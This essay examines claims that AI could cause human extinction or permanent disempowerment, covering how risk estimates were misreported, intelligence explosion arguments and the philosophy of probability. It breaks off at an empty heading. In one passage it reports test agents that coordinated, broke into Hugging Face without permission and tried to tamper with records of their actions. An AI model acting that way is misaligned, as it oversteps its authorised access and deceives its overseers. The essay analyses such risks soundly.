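# Judging the claim that AI could end or transform civilisation

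## What is claimed about AI, and the terms needed to judge it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and the heads of several companies that build AI, believe that future systems could kill every human being or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Many of them also believe that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, such as an end to ageing. Both beliefs mainly concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability at every mental task. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the warning to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who predicted machines more intelligent than people. Vinge drew on I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that such a machine would be the last thing people needed to invent. Klainerman thinks it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. In 2023 hundreds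 of AI researchers, along with the chief executives of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement contained no probability. Individuals had offered their own for years, and in September 2026 one of these numbers travelled around the world.

### The warnings of September 2026

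Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though that sentence gave no probability.

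The probability came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. Within a day, Hubinger backed Coxon on X, wrote that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Financial Express pointed out that this was Hubinger's own view, not his employer's forecast, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

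On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, the presenter asked whether he too would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton replied that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one, because people have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than they are. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said in the interview that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

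### How the number changed in retelling

Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* keeps that deadline, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade" and attributes the estimate to "researchers", although the body names one man. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post word for word, then a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. Both writers probably confused Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade". If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about four percentage points of it fall before the end of 2030, so "10% by 2030" is more than twice as strong a claim as Hubinger's.

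Some reports also attributed the 10% estimate to Jacob Coxon instead of Hubinger. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets both the person and the date wrong, although the key points below it correctly name Hubinger and the deadline. L’Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, also credited Coxon, as did 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on Business Insider.

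Other changes are easier to miss. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" and added "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition, and adding it turns an estimate of what will happen into an estimate of what will happen if people fail to act. LBC reported a greater than 10% chance that AI "could pose a species-ending risk", which is a much weaker claim than the same chance of extinction. Hubinger's wording is partly to blame, since his "it" follows a sentence about what AI *could* do, but the natural reading is that he meant the killing itself.

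### Four questions to ask of any estimate

To interpret a number like Hubinger's, a reader needs to know which outcome it concerns, by when, on what condition, and whose credence it is. (A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1.) The retellings above went wrong on all four points. The original speaker often doesn't specify one of them either.

The outcome is often unclear because of the slang term "p(doom)", which people in the field use for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That category includes more than extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a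 "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. Shendruk lists the same range as Amodei's p(doom) just after defining doom as human extinction, so the two articles attach the same estimate to different events. Scribner's other examples run from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts it at 99.99%. Much of that spread must be real disagreement about AI, but some of it may come from people defining doom differently.

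Some estimates also lack a deadline. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report based on the British Express, describes the views of Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies through the actions of a superintelligence. He expects the actions that will mostly decide the matter to be taken within the next few years, up to ten, but he sets no date for the deaths. His 50% therefore cannot be read as five times Hubinger's 10% over the same period.

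Irving has also explained how he arrived at 50%. Some years ago he put the risk between 10% and 90% and felt unable to be more exact. He later decided that the honest thing to do was give the middle of that range, and he expects his estimate to stay within it until humanity has either survived or not. His 50% is very different from the 50% a person assigns to a fair coin, because it is the midpoint of a wide range.

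Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if governments do not regulate AI and the companies do not slow down together. In the same exchange he said that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a Hindi report, explains this condition fairly carefully, but the editors left it out of the headline. Without it, the number misstates what Williams believes. Suppose someone agrees with his 70%, thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thinks either would remove the danger completely. That person's overall estimate of the risk of extinction within three years is 35%. Williams's own overall figure could be higher or lower, and we can't calculate it without knowing how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is and how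 much danger he thinks would remain.

Some speakers state a condition so loosely that it is unclear whether they meant one. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years and then said, in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, "It depends on what we do next." He may have averaged over everything people might do next, or he may have assumed that they will carry on as now. If he meant the second, his overall credence is below one in three, provided he thinks people might change course and that doing so would help.

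On Newsnight, Hinton judged somebody else's estimate of 10% to be within reason. A person can do that while holding a different number, so 10% may not be his own credence. Scribner reports that a month earlier he had told CNN 10% to 20%, and had called such estimates wild guesses and gut feeling.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction means that no human beings are left alive. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose the power to decide what happens to them and to the world, and no later generation can recover it. They might live comfortably or badly under AI systems that they can neither overrule nor switch off.

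The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both. In work that began in 2002, he defined it as a threat either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a threat comes true, which for humanity means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of its future prospects. A war that killed half the world's people would be the worst event in history, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent.

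Such a war would still be a global catastrophe. Organisers of forecasting tournaments, who need a threshold that a judge could check, have defined that term as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths. A global catastrophe need not be existential, and an existential catastrophe need not meet this threshold, because AI systems could in principle take lasting control without killing anyone. Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so a person's credence in existential catastrophe by a given deadline cannot be lower than their credence in extinction by then. Their credence in existential catastrophe can be higher or lower than their credence in global catastrophe.

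"Catastrophic" on its own can mean much less than any of these. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) survey of experts in which it meant one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm on the scale of a civilisation. The Covid-19 pandemic exceeded the first two thresholds many times over. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of the survey's results, with figures of up to 21.5% for the period to 2030. A hurried reader could easily mistake these for chances of extinction.

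### The promised benefits

Irving thinks superintelligence is about as likely as not to kill everyone, but he also expects extraordinary benefits from it if people manage to align it. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of a podcast interview, lists what he thinks could follow within years or decades: solutions to ageing, advanced nanotechnology, software without bugs, the colonisation of space, and mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). He argues that scientists rely much more on hunches and rules of thumb than on step-by-step deduction, and that a superintelligence could have far better hunches, test them in huge numbers of automated experiments, and replace some experiments with accurate simulation. He thinks such a system could arrive in two to three years but might take ten or twenty.

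He does not think the science alone would make the future good for people. Once machines can both produce and consume everything, humans may no longer matter to the economy, and market forces would give nobody a reason to look after them. AI systems would have to be built to protect people's access to resources and their political influence. Without this protection, people could be permanently disempowered even in a world that has the cures and the spaceships.

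The hope and the fear also assume that a machine could invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human help. Klainerman argues that AI's recent successes in mathematics, though impressive, do not show that it can do either. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a superintelligence that kills everyone or one that ends ageing.

### Credence, odds and expected value

A credence of 0 means certainty that a claim is false, and a credence of 1 means certainty that it is true. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction within ten years is as confident of it as of drawing, blindfolded, the one black ball from a bag of ten. The comparison shows how strong the belief is, but not where it came from. The odds of drawing the black ball come from counting the balls, but nobody has a collection of past worlds to count. For that reason, critics such as Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a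 hunch with a percent sign", doubt that the number means anything. Survival would not prove the believer wrong either, because they already think it nine times as likely as extinction.

The same belief can be expressed as odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. Irving's old range of 10% to 90% becomes odds of 1 to 9 at the bottom, which would mean he thought everyone's death nine times less likely than the alternative, and 9 to 1 at the top, which would mean he thought it nine times more likely. Odds of 1 to 9 mean a chance of one in ten, not one in nine as people often assume, because the 9 counts only the cases against.

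Expected value takes into account how much outcomes matter as well as how likely they are. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a vaccine programme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 100 lives. The programme will never save exactly 100 people, despite the name "expected value", but the figure allows comparison with other choices. Someone who cares only about expected value would prefer this programme to one certain to save 80 people. The same calculation for AI would require a value for extinction and a value for the benefits that Irving describes, and people disagree about those values at least as much as they disagree about the probabilities.

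## Why AI's effect on humanity is treated as a pivotal question

People who rank AI above most other problems don't usually rely on a number like Hubinger's. They rely on an argument with five premises:

1. AI may come to do most intellectual work, including the research that makes AI better.
2. If it does, the world will change at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution.
3. The change could turn out anywhere from catastrophic to enormously good.
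4. Some of the possible outcomes are permanent.
5. What people choose to do soon affects which outcome they get.

Someone can accept all five and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. A person who rejects one of them can still worry about AI, but has less reason to think it should come before other problems.

### AI that does AI research

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make but, as Klainerman notes, only if it remained controllable enough. Good also wrote that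 humanity's survival depended on building one early, which is nearly the opposite of today's warnings.

Because Good reasoned from a definition, his argument can't show that anyone will build the machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, looked for evidence that such an explosion is under way. The 22 authors include Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years.

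Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic later estimated that the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

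An experiment from April 2026 is closer to actual research. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

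METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to handle research projects that take people several months. However, METR's tests are close to the limit of what they can measure. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near that limit.

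By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work, but people still chose the goals. Anthropic wrote that a system able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for progress to speed up without increasing human help, but think the gains were probably getting close to that level.

Klainerman doubts that gains of this kind will ever produce a machine that improves itself. AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery, but people build the framework and set the target. He asks what target would have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years of attempts, chemists have produced many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another.

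Anthropic replies that AI research seldom depends on such leaps. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, each person who can pick them will be able to direct far more work. I think this answers Klainerman on whether AI could do *most* intellectual work. It is weaker as a defence of Good's intelligence explosion, because a loop that needs a human idea every few years will stall until someone has one. The comparison with chemistry is also a little unfair to the AI companies, because they already have a working process of improvement and can replace the people in it one task at a time.

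Researchers were divided before the 2026 figures came out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw large obstacles.

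Either group could be the biased one. Company researchers have seen progress up close, but convinced believers are more likely to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The sample can't show which group is biased, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 took part, ten of whom came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

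### Faster research and a changed world

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI took over AI research, OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. More researchers may not necessarily mean faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists measure this balance using the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times a technology's quality doubles when the total effort put into it doubles once. If AI supplies all the effort, each doubling in quality comes sooner than the last when this number is above 1, and progress slows when it is below 1.

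Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With that study's averages, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency, according to a separate estimate. On these assumptions, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

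This estimate is shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data also come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may be due to more hardware. The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power or data. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the models, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

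Growth may also be limited by the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Progress could still become many times faster than it is now without running away in Ord's sense.

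The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, which would hold even if all these obstacles disappeared. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In slides of the same title, Narayanan divides the path to social change into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and work to suit the new motors.

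In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI that improved its own design would not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that human labour will become superfluous. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, they expect people to spend a growing share of their working time directing and controlling AI.

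Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and could probably accept the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which took generations. Their dispute with Chan and colleagues is mainly about speed. Chan and colleagues concede that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

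Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. An incident in July 2026 is awkward for that claim because it involved agents that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the test was poorly contained, and that better containment is the sort of ordinary safety engineering they recommend.

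They also warn against looking for a middle position between their view and the expectation of imminent superintelligence, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology changes society. They say that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. An outsider can still be unsure which view is right and give, say, a 70% probability to one and 30% to the other.

### Outcomes from cures to extinction

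The abilities that would make AI useful are also the ones that would make it dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests AI could bring much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Chan and colleagues expect medical cures to arrive years or decades early, but new threats could arrive early too, and defences may not keep up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to patients one at a time, while a virus spreads by itself.

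Critics mostly accept the benefits but question the catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI systems without solving alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Klainerman thinks the dangers that deserve immediate attention come from people who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or avoid responsibility. But such misuse could itself lead to catastrophe. Chan and colleagues worry that a government or company far ahead in AI could escape the checks that now limit its power.

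Another common objection is that a machine would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this his main argument in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts it among the first thoughts people have on the subject, which others answered long ago. The Hugging Face attack suggests one answer. The agents pursued an aim by means that OpenAI had not authorised, whether or not they wanted anything.

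Catastrophe of some kind is therefore hard to rule out, but the argument also depends on some of the outcomes being permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains that people normally make technology safe by learning from failures, as they did with aircraft and bridges, but could not do so after an existential catastrophe. Any protection would have to work the first time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

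Extinction is permanent, but permanent disempowerment is harder to believe in, because every tyranny so far has fallen or may yet fall. Grey and Segerie themselves mention an analysis that found it extremely unlikely that civilisation would collapse and never recover. The usual reply to the point about tyrannies is that past rulers grew old and depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them. Chan and colleagues argue that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This would make lasting rule easier, but not necessarily permanent.

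### Whether choices made soon matter

New laws and institutions can take years to set up, so if an intelligence explosion took only months, governments would have no time to create them after it began. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to act beforehand by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, developing ways of slowing it down, and preparing for the consequences.

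Early action requires foresight, but people are bad at predicting how technology will affect society. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged. They say a person at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories, but not for electricity or computers. They prefer to make institutions resilient enough to respond to harms nobody foresaw.

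Some measures are worth taking even if nobody can predict far ahead. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One feared that such limits would block useful work if set early and be worthless if set late. But almost all favoured more transparency. Requiring companies to report how they use AI internally would help governments notice an intelligence explosion, and would be a fairly small burden if none came. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurement, and have worked on a joint statement with Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who expect superintelligence soon.

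### The case from people now alive

Even if the five premises are true, it isn't obvious how much priority AI deserves. One way to judge is to count only people alive today. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. He sits on the advisory panel of an institute set up to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and turned to AI safety himself.

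The figure comes from multiplying a world population of over eight billion by 0.001, so Gowers must mean a fall of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If he meant a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the gain would be a tenth as large.

Anyone who thinks it is good to save lives can accept the ethical premise of this case, whether or not they care about people who do not yet exist. The weak point is that nobody has shown that a particular institute, treaty or research project would lower the risk by 0.1 points, and the same money and effort could save lives with more certainty elsewhere.

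### The case from future generations

Nick Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk rests mainly on people who have not been born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live around the stars of our local group of galaxy clusters, and calculated that each second of delay in settling them loses about 10^14 potential lives. He still put safety well ahead of speed, because a delay of a few decades is tiny compared with the lifetime of a galaxy, while extinction would prevent all of those lives. In a 2013 paper, he estimated that the Earth alone could still support at least 10^16 human lives. If so, Gowers's 0.1 points would amount to ten trillion lives, more than a million times as many as when only living people count.

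Some philosophers reject this argument because they do not think failing to create a person harms anyone. Others distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by a vast value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts both steps for the sake of argument and still finds the result is usually modest.

His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then

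*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose that people now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself, plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives the gain:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

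The risk *r* has cancelled out. If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, and removing a tenth of it adds a tenth of a century. One more century of human life is still a great deal, but it is far less than Bostrom's figures, because extinction remains likely soon afterwards.

Oddly, the model implies that the higher someone thinks the constant risk is, the less they should value removing one percentage point of it. If the risk is 20% per century, one percentage point is a twentieth of the danger, and removing it gains a twentieth of a century. Removing the same point gains a full century if the risk is 1%, because it is then the whole danger.

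Reducing this century's risk brings an astronomical gain only if the risk soon falls to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last another 10,000, so removing all of this century's risk adds 2,000 expected centuries. If the risk instead stays at 20% for twenty centuries before it falls, the gain shrinks to about 30 centuries, because humanity will probably die out in one of the other nineteen.

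Several writers expect a short dangerous period, which they call the time of perils, followed by a long safe one. Risk might fall because people settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone, or because an aligned superintelligence protects them from every other threat. Thorstad finds the reasons offered so far too weak to support such a large fall in risk. Space settlement may not help against AI, since a hostile superintelligence could presumably travel too. An aligned superintelligence is a better candidate, but it would have to keep the risk low for thousands of centuries.

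### Whether this is the most influential time

If the risk really will fall so far, people alive today are in an extraordinary position. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued, first in a 2019 forum post and then in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, that they should be slow to believe this. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, the chance that a particular century is the most influential is one in a million before looking at any evidence. Raising that to 10% would take evidence more than 100,000 times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. Arguments about the future are rarely that reliable, so when one seems to show that we live at the most influential time in history, a mistake in the argument may be the better explanation. MacAskill grants that the present may be unusually influential, but doubts that it is the most influential time. He suggests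 that later generations, who will know more, may be able to make better use of the resources we leave them.

Ord replied that MacAskill had started from the wrong prior, meaning how likely a person thinks something is before considering the evidence. MacAskill's prior gives every century the same chance of being the decisive one. But extinction or a permanent takeover can happen only once, and afterwards nobody has anything left to decide. The decisive century is therefore more likely to come early than late.

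A rule due to the mathematician Laplace shows how much this changes. Under the rule, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Human beings have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the chance that the decisive event comes in this one starts at roughly one in 3,000. Reaching 10% then requires evidence only about 330 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But the rule's answer depends on when the count begins. Starting in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, leaves no completed centuries to count, and the chance becomes one in two.

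Neither prior is obviously correct. MacAskill still treats AI as urgent despite his doubts, as shown by *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he later co-wrote. The dispute matters much less to anyone who counts only people now alive, because cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save the same eight million expected lives even if a later century turned out to be far more influential.

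## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, but said in the same answer that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Whether these statements are consistent depends on what a probability is.

### Counts, theories and beliefs

On the simplest view, a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens. If 30 out of every 1,000 drivers in a city crash in a year, the probability of a crash is 3%. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, explains why this fails for single events. If someone tosses a fair coin only once, it lands heads in either all of its tosses or none, so its probability of heads would be 1 or 0. Richard von Mises, who defended a more elaborate version of the view, accepted that "probability of death" has no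 meaning for a single person. By that standard, the probability that AI kills everyone has no meaning either. But von Mises defined probability by an infinite series of trials, so "probability of death" would be just as meaningless for a million people, yet life insurers use it.

A probability can also come from a theory. A radioactive atom decays only once, yet physicists can calculate its chance of decaying within the next year, because the law they use has passed tests on vast numbers of other atoms. A unique event can therefore have a reliable probability, as long as it follows laws that people have tested elsewhere.

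Hubinger's 10% is a credence, or degree of belief, based on neither a count nor a tested theory. Critics who call such numbers meaningless usually ask what could make a belief 10% strong instead of 5% or 20%. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently in the 1920s and early 1930s, both proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept on it.

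### Bets, and why nobody can collect on extinction

De Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the price at which they would be equally ready to buy or sell a bet on it. For example, someone who would be equally ready to buy or sell a ticket for £30, when it pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

Betting prices also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man's credence is 0.4 that the first of two rival parties will win an election outright, 0.3 that the second will, and only 0.6 that one or the other will. A bookmaker can sell him £100 tickets on the two parties for £40 and £30, and buy from him, for £60, a ticket that pays £100 if either wins. The man loses £10 whatever the result, because if either party wins, he must pay out the £100 he collects. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against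 a person whose credences obey the rules.

But following the rules of probability only makes a person's beliefs consistent with each other. Someone can be 99.9% sure of an absurd claim without breaking those rules, so consistency is not enough to judge whether Hubinger's estimate is better than LeCun's much lower one.

Extinction causes a further problem for bets. A ticket that pays £100 if humanity dies out by 2036 is worthless even to someone who is sure that it will, because nobody would be left to pay the money or spend it. A man in Britain placed a similar bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. If the ticket instead pays £100 if humanity survives, a buyer with a 10% credence in extinction should value it at £90, but might as well pay almost £100 (ignoring interest), because they would lose the money only if they were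 dead. Share prices have the same problem. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, pointed out that markets can price the end of a company but not the end of the world.

A believer could instead take £90 now and promise to repay £100 in 2036 if anyone is alive. That bet works, but the terms people accept would also depend on interest rates and on how badly they want the money. Many philosophers therefore ask only what price a person would regard as fair, without requiring an actual bet. This keeps the definition usable, but nobody loses money by naming a price they have barely thought about. Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job over the danger has staked something, but it would be hard to work out from that decision how probable they think the danger is.

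### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using existing estimates of existential risk from AI, though they do not object in principle to giving unique events probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing the number from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

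Past cases are a good basis for estimating probabilities in car insurance, where the estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts. They work less well in politics, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters for decades, argues that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, resembled other failed negotiations and other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can use these cases to resolve the main unknowns, which are whether people will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

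Their example of a successful deduction is the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often much larger ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide. Together, the two estimates give the probability of such a catastrophe. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and the estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

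The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that judgement must draw on past cases or a theory, so a forecaster who has neither is guessing. They looked at the reasons participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and kill everyone by accident. Another, more reassuring reason was that it might seek its resources in space. Anybody could have thought of these. They also think a good record of forecasting elections would no more make a forecaster credible about AI than about an alien landing.

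The last premise is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One policy they have in mind is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would disadvantage people who benefit from such models. Those people deserve an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide. The premise applies only to governments, so private companies and academics may use whatever forecasts they like.

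### How well the premises hold up

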